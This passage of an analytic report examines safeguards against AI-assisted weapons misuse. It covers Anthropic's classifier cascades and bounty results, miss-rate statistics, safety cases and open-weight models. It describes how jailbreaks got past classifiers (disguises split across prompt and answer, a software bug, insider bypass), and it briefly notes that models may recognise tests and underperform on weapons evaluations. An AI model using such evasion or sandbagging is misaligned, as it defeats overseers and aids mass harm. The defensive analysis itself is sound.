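A later version was much more practical. It cut the success rate of a set of synthetic jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing computing costs by 23.7% and refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure isn't very precise, because it represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. This doesn't show up in an average over all traffic, because most users never ask about anything close to the forbidden subjects, though a chemist may do so every day.

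Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the same system, describes a week-long public demonstration in February 2025 in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. For five days nobody got through all eight, but by the end four participants had, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. Anthropic notes that participants, unlike real attackers, had an automated grader to tell them when an answer was good enough, and that it left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared.

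Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that building a weapon takes many steps and that a novice needs help with nearly all of them. In a simple model, they give an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If ten steps were independent, the chance of ten detailed answers would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But an attacker who gets past the classifiers on one step has probably found a method that works on similar steps, so the true chance would be higher. Partial answers might also be enough for someone with some training.

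One report from the HackerOne programme at first looked like a universal jailbreak. A classifier had flagged the model's answer, but a programming error in the software that should have stopped the answer let the model continue for up to 128 tokens. An error like that can defeat any number of detectors at once if they all rely on the same software.

### The two-stage system of January 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which was developed in response to a blind spot in the older design. One classifier had seen only the prompt and the other only the answer. Attackers found ways to disguise harmful material so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked dangerous without the other. These disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise and to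 49% with another. An attacker who got through would often have received worse answers, but Cunningham and colleagues expected people to find disguises that reduced the model's ability less.

They fixed the blind spot with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. This made the safeguards use 50% more compute, so they added a classifier that needs less compute to screen all the traffic first. In the final design, this first classifier is a linear probe, a simple formula that multiplies numbers from the model's internal state by fixed weights and adds up the results. The model already calculates those numbers to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no compute.

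The final system works as follows:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues. This happens with about 94.5% of traffic.
3. The other 5.5% goes to a classifier that Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.
4. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 55% for the probe and 45% for the classifier, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high. This happens with 0.05% of traffic.

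Out of a million exchanges, the probe would flag about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500. If the system refused everything the probe flagged, it would refuse 110 times as many. The probe's high false-alarm rate does little harm here because an alarm only leads to a check that takes little compute and that the user doesn't notice. If 100 of the million exchanges were attacks and the system caught 95 of them, 19% of its refusals would be correct, compared with under 1% for the single detector in the earlier example.

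Averaging the scores is a compromise between the two rules for combining detectors. A very confident probe can outweigh a doubtful classifier, or the reverse. This helps only if the two make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks and found that the probe's scores agreed less with an ordinary classifier's scores than two ordinary classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute.

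The probes Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did far worse. The better one blocked 89% of plain harmful requests to Vicuna but none of the prompts their search had adapted. The search could check each prompt against the probe hundreds of times and see how likely the model was to comply, whereas people attacking Claude see only its answers and refusals. Anthropic's probe also reads every layer of the model instead of one, which made it considerably more accurate in tests on old attacks. It isn't clear how well Anthropic's probe would work against an attacker with as much access as that search had.

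Anthropic tested each stage of the design through its reward programme, with prizes of up to $35,000. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Share of real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries |
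|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues call these the strongest results of the four systems.

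The saving in computing is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. The final system had one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28 per million. The older design had a rate of about 19 per million, so the final system could be no harder to break. All three newer systems did better than the older design, which makes some improvement likely, but the counts are too small to rank the three.

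Anthropic reports in its summary that the final system adds only about 1% to computing costs and refuses 87% fewer harmless requests than the original classifiers. The 87% is the drop from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 to 0.05%. Refusals were only about a third lower than with the older design in the table, which Anthropic had rebuilt and adjusted, and slightly higher than with the cascade of two classifiers. Much of the 87% therefore came from better training and thresholds, not from the probe. The 0.05% covers a month in which the system judged real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, including any actual attacks, so the false-alarm rate may be a little lower. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did, so scientists probably still get more than their share of the false alarms.

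Anthropic employees wrote both papers, and the figures in the table come from the company's programme. The UK's AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and FAR.AI also attacked various versions of the classifiers. FAR.AI later estimated what it costs to jailbreak newer models. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, with considerable effort and automated tools. Participants in the programme had sent that system 569,000 queries without finding one.

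## Settings where a single miss is catastrophic

Anthropic built its constitutional classifiers to keep people from getting help with weapons that could kill thousands. A bank can judge its fraud filter by the share of fraud it stops, because it suffers millions of similar losses every year. The share of misuse stopped is a poor guide to a danger that may never happen, or may do more harm in a day than all other misuse combined.

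### Two filters that miss 1%

Suppose two filters each miss 1% of attacks. One protects a shop from 10,000 attempted thefts a year, each worth $100. The other faces 10 attackers a year, each of whom would kill 5,000 people if they got through.

| | 10,000 thefts of $100 | 10 attacks that could each kill 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm a year without the filter | $1,000,000 | 50,000 deaths |
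| Expected harm a year with the filter | $10,000 | 500 deaths |
| Share of expected harm prevented | 99% | 99% |
| Chance of at least one success in a year | almost 100% | 9.6% |

The shop's owner can roughly predict its yearly losses, which total between $8,000 and $12,000 in 95 years out of 100, and can cover them by raising prices slightly. By contrast, attacks kill nobody in about nine years out of ten and at least 5,000 people in the other year, so no year brings the average of 500 deaths. The chance of at least one such attack over a decade is 63%.

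The filter against mass killing is still far more valuable than the shop's. Without it, all ten attacks would succeed every year. Halving its misses would save an expected 250 more lives a year, whereas the shop could never gain more than $10,000 a year from a better filter. The filter against mass killing is therefore not worthless, but the remaining danger is unacceptable. To bring the yearly chance of a disaster down to one in 1,000, the filter would need a miss rate of 0.01%.

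A good record is weak evidence that the filter has reached that level, because a filter that missed 5% of these attacks would still have a 60% chance of going a year without a disaster.

The more harm a missed attack would do, the lower an operator should set the threshold for blocking. Blocking a request makes sense if the probability that it is an attack, multiplied by the harm of answering it, exceeds the cost of refusing an honest user. If a wrongful refusal costs $5 and a theft costs $100, the operator should block requests that are more than about 5% likely to be attacks. If answering an attacker would add $10 million in expected harm, the threshold falls to one in 2 million, and many innocent questions about biology would be blocked.

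According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic. To make false alarms less disruptive, it sent blocked questions to a less capable model, Opus 5, instead of refusing them. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%. Fable 5 still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't yet use it for much of their work. The announcement gives no miss rate for either version, so an outsider can't tell whether the change that helped honest users also made the classifier easier to evade.

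### Four conditions that make a miss worse

Apart from the number of victims, at least four conditions make a miss more dangerous, and they don't always occur together.

| Condition | Help with a biological weapon | Data theft through an AI agent | Weapon carried onto an aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the harm | Yes | Yes, once a stranger has the data | Yes |
| The attacker isn't seeking profit | Usually | Sometimes | Usually |
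| Others can copy a success | Easily | Easily | With difficulty |
| Defenders have no time to respond | Usually not, since the work takes months | Yes | Mostly |

Refunds make card fraud tolerable, but they can't remedy irreversible harm. Irreversible harm can still be small. For example, a leaked lunch invitation can't be made private again any more than a leaked customer database can, but it does much less damage.

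Deterrence is less reliable against attackers who aren't seeking profit. Someone willing to die in an attack has no break-even point of the kind that Ebel and Mitra calculate. Obstacles that would deter a thief only slow a terrorist down, though the delay still matters because the terrorist can run out of money or time, or the police may arrive first.

A low miss rate can be misleading when attackers copy each other. In the example with ten attackers, suppose the first to get through shares the method, and the other nine use it before anyone fixes the weakness. The chance of a disaster in a given year is still 9.6%, but when one happens, all ten attacks now succeed. Expected deaths rise from 500 to about 4,800, although the filter's miss rate against a new attacker hasn't changed.

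Bans and patches can only prevent harm that hasn't happened yet, so they depend most on the time available to respond. An agent can send a company's customer records to a stranger within seconds, and the operator will probably learn of the theft too late. The operator therefore has to rely on limits on what the agent can access, rather than on a quick response. Developing a biological weapon takes much longer. Since a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic has assumed that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would give the company a chance to close the account or fix the weakness before the attacker has finished.

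### Leaky screening at airports

Airports have screened passengers for weapons for decades, but the screening misses many of them. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, a miss rate of about 96%. In 2017 it reported a miss rate of around 80% in a later round of tests. The investigators knew the screening procedures, so an ordinary attacker might succeed less often than they did, though a well-prepared one might do as well.

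Schneier, who doubts that prompt injection can be prevented in general, argued in 2015 that airport screening only has to be good enough to discourage someone from building a plot around beating it. An attacker caught with a bomb goes to prison and may expose accomplices, so even a moderate chance of capture should deter a sensible terrorist. He thought a miss rate of 95% was too high but 20% would be low enough.

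The effect also depends on the size of the plot. If screeners stop each attacker 5% of the time, a lone bomber has a 95% chance of getting through, but a group of ten has a 40% chance of having at least one member stopped. Screening that misses most attackers could therefore discourage large plots while doing little about lone attackers.

Attacks on US aircraft remained very rare while checkpoints were missing most test weapons. The checkpoints may have deterred people anyway, since attackers didn't know the miss rate until the press published it, or perhaps hardly anyone was trying. The rarity of attacks fits both explanations, and Schneier took it as a reason to go back to the lighter screening used before 2001.

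A defense may also weaken the attacks it misses, a benefit that its miss rate doesn't capture. After a man failed to blow up an airliner near Detroit in 2009, Schneier argued that screening had forced the bomb's maker to choose a less reliable design. If he was right, the checkpoint helped save the passengers even though it missed the bomb. Disguising a request to get it past a language model's filters can similarly make the answers worse, as happened with Claude Opus 4.

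### How much testing can prove

An airport can learn that its screening is bad from 70 tests. To establish that a detector almost never fails takes far more. If the miss rate is p, the chance that a detector stops all of n independent test attacks is (1 − p)^n. A perfect result rules out, with 95% confidence, any miss rate for which this chance is below 5%. The highest remaining p satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

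because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Seventy perfect tests would therefore leave a miss rate of up to about 4% possible, and 3,000 would leave one of up to 0.1%. To show that a detector misses no more than one attack in a million, a tester needs about 3 million attempts without a single failure. One failure raises the number to about 4.7 million.

A program could make 3 million attempts for $150,000 at 5 cents each, but skilled people are much slower. Participants attacking the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ made about 114 queries an hour. At that speed, 3 million queries would take one person 13 years of full-time work. Many of them would also be variations on the same idea, which count for less than independent attempts.

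The larger problem is that the bound covers only attacks like those in the test. If an attacker invents a new method the following week, the test included no relevant trials. For this reason, Timm and colleagues warn that passing their jailbreak tests doesn't guarantee a model's security.

Operators can't fill the gap by counting real attacks, because there are too few. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a report on misuse it had disrupted since the previous December. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases from the report in which biological research could have contributed to weapons. Anthropic then banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards. But Common Dreams notes that the company found no concrete evidence that any of the scientists meant harm, and that the work may have been for vaccines or cures.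 All five cases could therefore be false alarms, and an operator in this position may never learn whether its detector has stopped a real attacker.

### From delay to an estimate of harm

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power also have to make decisions about disasters too rare to measure by counting them. They write safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular context. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) applies the idea to a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

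Their method doesn't ask whether attackers can beat the safeguards. It assumes that they can and measures how long it takes:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to know.
2. Paid testers try to get the answers, and the developer records how much time they spend for each one.
3. The developer adds the time that attackers would lose to bans. Testers keep their accounts, but every offence that would have led to a ban adds to their recorded time. A separate team finds out how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.
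4. The developer uses these times to estimate how many attackers would finish their project.

The last step needs some mathematics. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a success, f(t) the distribution of time that attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Safeguards change p(t). An attacker who makes Q requests a day to an unguarded assistant needs r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, the attacker needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success, where E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. The developer calculates the harm with the guarded assistant, subtracts the harm that would occur with no assistant, and compares the difference with a limit set in advance.

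As a hypothetical example, suppose ten people a year begin a project, and anyone who completes it has a 10% chance of success. With an unguarded assistant, the project takes 60 requests at one a day. Safeguards add half a day of jailbreaking per request, or 30 days in total. The provider also closes an account after every six harmful requests, so the attacker needs nine replacement accounts. Each replacement takes ten days, which adds another 90 days.

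| Assistant | Days needed | People who persist that long | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Unguarded | 60 | 30% | 0.30 |
| Guarded | 180 | 5% | 0.05 |

The unguarded assistant adds 0.29 successful attacks a year, or about one every three and a half years. The guarded one adds 0.04, or one every 25 years. The safeguards therefore prevent 86% of the added harm, even though every request in this example eventually gets an answer, which is complete failure by the usual measure. Three-quarters of the delay comes from closing accounts, which is only possible because the detector flags most failed attempts.

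This approach also handles attackers who don't care about money, because it replaces the profit calculation with an estimate of how long people persist. But nobody has good data on how long people who want to commit mass murder keep trying. If 15% rather than 5% of them would persist for 180 days, the guarded assistant would add 0.14 successful attacks a year instead of 0.04. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and they try to compensate with cautious assumptions. For instance, their testers can choose the easiest requests in any order, while a real attacker needs particular answers at particular times.

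The safety case also has to account for a sudden failure of the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that makes them useless overnight. The estimated harm still rises gradually, because people partway through a project need time to finish it. In their illustrative example, harm takes three months to exceed the limit, and the developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month. If an attacker could do the damage within days, a month would be much too slow. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make where harm comes quickly or needs only a few requests, and it would not work for an agent that can leak a database in one message.

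The argument depends on the assistant behaving in tests as it does in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues could argue that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably. That claim is now harder to rely on. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that newer models increasingly recognise tests and may do worse, deliberately or not, in a trial of how much they help with weapons. Feakins uses methods from older safety-critical industries to work through a safety case that considers deceptive models and weapons capabilities together.

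### Anthropic's argument and the traffic it overlooked

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report makes a similar argument about real products, but without calculating expected harm. In it, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

The report focuses on universal jailbreaks that anyone can find with an internet search and that don't make the model's answers much worse. Anthropic had earlier predicted that one would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. An attacker who needed help on 60 separate days would need 300 to 600 days to get it, unless they saved up their questions for the days when the jailbreak worked. As of February, Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak since it upgraded its classifiers in May 2025. It was paying up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and more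 than 100 people a month were looking for them, but fixing the ones they found had taken longer than it hoped.

The argument is weaker if a short conversation is enough. Anthropic admits it isn't confident about this, but says its classifiers would still block many brief requests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thinks a single exchange could help a great deal, because an attacker may be stuck on just one problem. Someone who has solved everything else would need only a jailbreak that works for an afternoon, not months of guidance.

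Clymer and colleagues' safety case also makes a more basic assumption, that the developer will keep its safeguards in place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic failed to do this from May 2025 to April 2026, when the blocking classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the logging, so nobody received an alert. Anthropic acknowledged in August that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

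Anthropic then had a model check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the rest from authorised attack tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clear misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap led to real harm, but now thinks other such gaps are more likely than it had believed. It changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low".

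thezvi suspects that anyone who defeats Anthropic's safeguards may well bypass the classifiers rather than fool them. Three million tests without a miss wouldn't have revealed this problem, because every attack in such a test reaches the classifiers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly treats insiders as a separate danger, since they can bypass monitoring and identity checks that would stop an outsider.

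### What an attacker still needs after a miss

A person who gets an answer from a chatbot doesn't yet have a weapon. They still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and they must work without being noticed. These obstacles make each miss less dangerous, sometimes much less.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI systems match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but that there is substantial uncertainty about the practical risk, partly because production is physically difficult. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) examines whether AI can make an unskilled person competent at laboratory work, where much of the necessary knowledge comes from years of practice and doesn't appear in written instructions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that models help a great deal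 with information, but that the measured help with carrying out a complete attack remains low and uncertain.

In one of Anthropic's trials, novices had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. But every participant made at least one critical error that would have caused the plan to fail.

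These obstacles protect less against people who have already overcome them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that organised groups can turn information into a working operation more easily than a lone attacker, because they can pool skills and equipment. Newer models are also more capable than the one in the trial. In 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help even well-resourced groups.

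Multiplying the chances of each step can also be falsely reassuring. For entirely new weapons, Anthropic's August report gives each potential attacker a 1 to 10% chance of trying, each attempt a 1 to 10% chance of success, and each finished weapon a 5 to 20% chance of use within a decade. With ten potential attackers, the result is between one in 20,000 and one in 50 per decade, the range thezvi quotes from the report. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, so the calculation hardly narrows the risk. thezvi objects that the report describes secret state weapons programmes as likely to exist already, which makes a 1% chance of an attempt look far too low, and that laboratories have accidentally released pathogens before.

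Anthropic points out that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected losses. Its February report cites an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, which would make the expected U.S. loss $160 billion a year. A detector that prevented only a tenth of that loss would be worth $16 billion a year.

### Switching to a model without a detector

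That calculation does not account for attackers who switch to another model when they meet a good detector. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists could try different models until one helps them.

FAR.AI's researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, to write the harmful requests for their tests. They also used open-weight models to rate how dangerous the requests were, because commercial models frequently refused.

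An open-weight model removes most of the obstacles in Clymer and colleagues' calculation. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the detector, so no alarm goes off, there is no account to close, and the user doesn't have to install later patches. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly wrote in July 2026 that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to such models and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He opposes banning open-weight models and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic competes with the makers of open models, so it has a commercial interest in the question, though the technical point doesn't depend on that.

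A detector on the best commercial model can therefore prevent only the harm that this model would add to what an attacker can do with other tools. In the invented example, suppose a freely available model cut the project from 300 days to 120, and 12% of attackers would persist that long. They would carry out 0.12 successful attacks a year without using the guarded assistant, which takes 180 days. Without safeguards, attackers would use the assistant instead, finish in 60 days, and carry out 0.30 successful attacks a year, so the safeguards would still prevent 0.18 attacks a year. Once a freely available model could also do the job in 60 days, the safeguards would prevent nothing.

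Anthropic's February rating partly avoids this issue. The company judged that the risk added by its own models was very low, and that the risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices. FAR.AI's results show that developers don't all have similar practices, so the second judgement assumes a condition that hasn't been met yet.

A guarded model's advantage lasts until others catch up. Amodei thinks Chinese developers can get within a few months of the leading American models by training on those models' answers. A few months' delay would be useful if societies used it to prepare. Clymer and colleagues mention such preparation as an alternative to safeguards, since it can reduce an attack's chance of success or the damage it does, whichever model the attacker uses. In cybersecurity, developers could spend the time finding and fixing weaknesses in important software.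 Preparation is harder in biology, where Amodei expects defence against a new pandemic virus to take years even in the best case.
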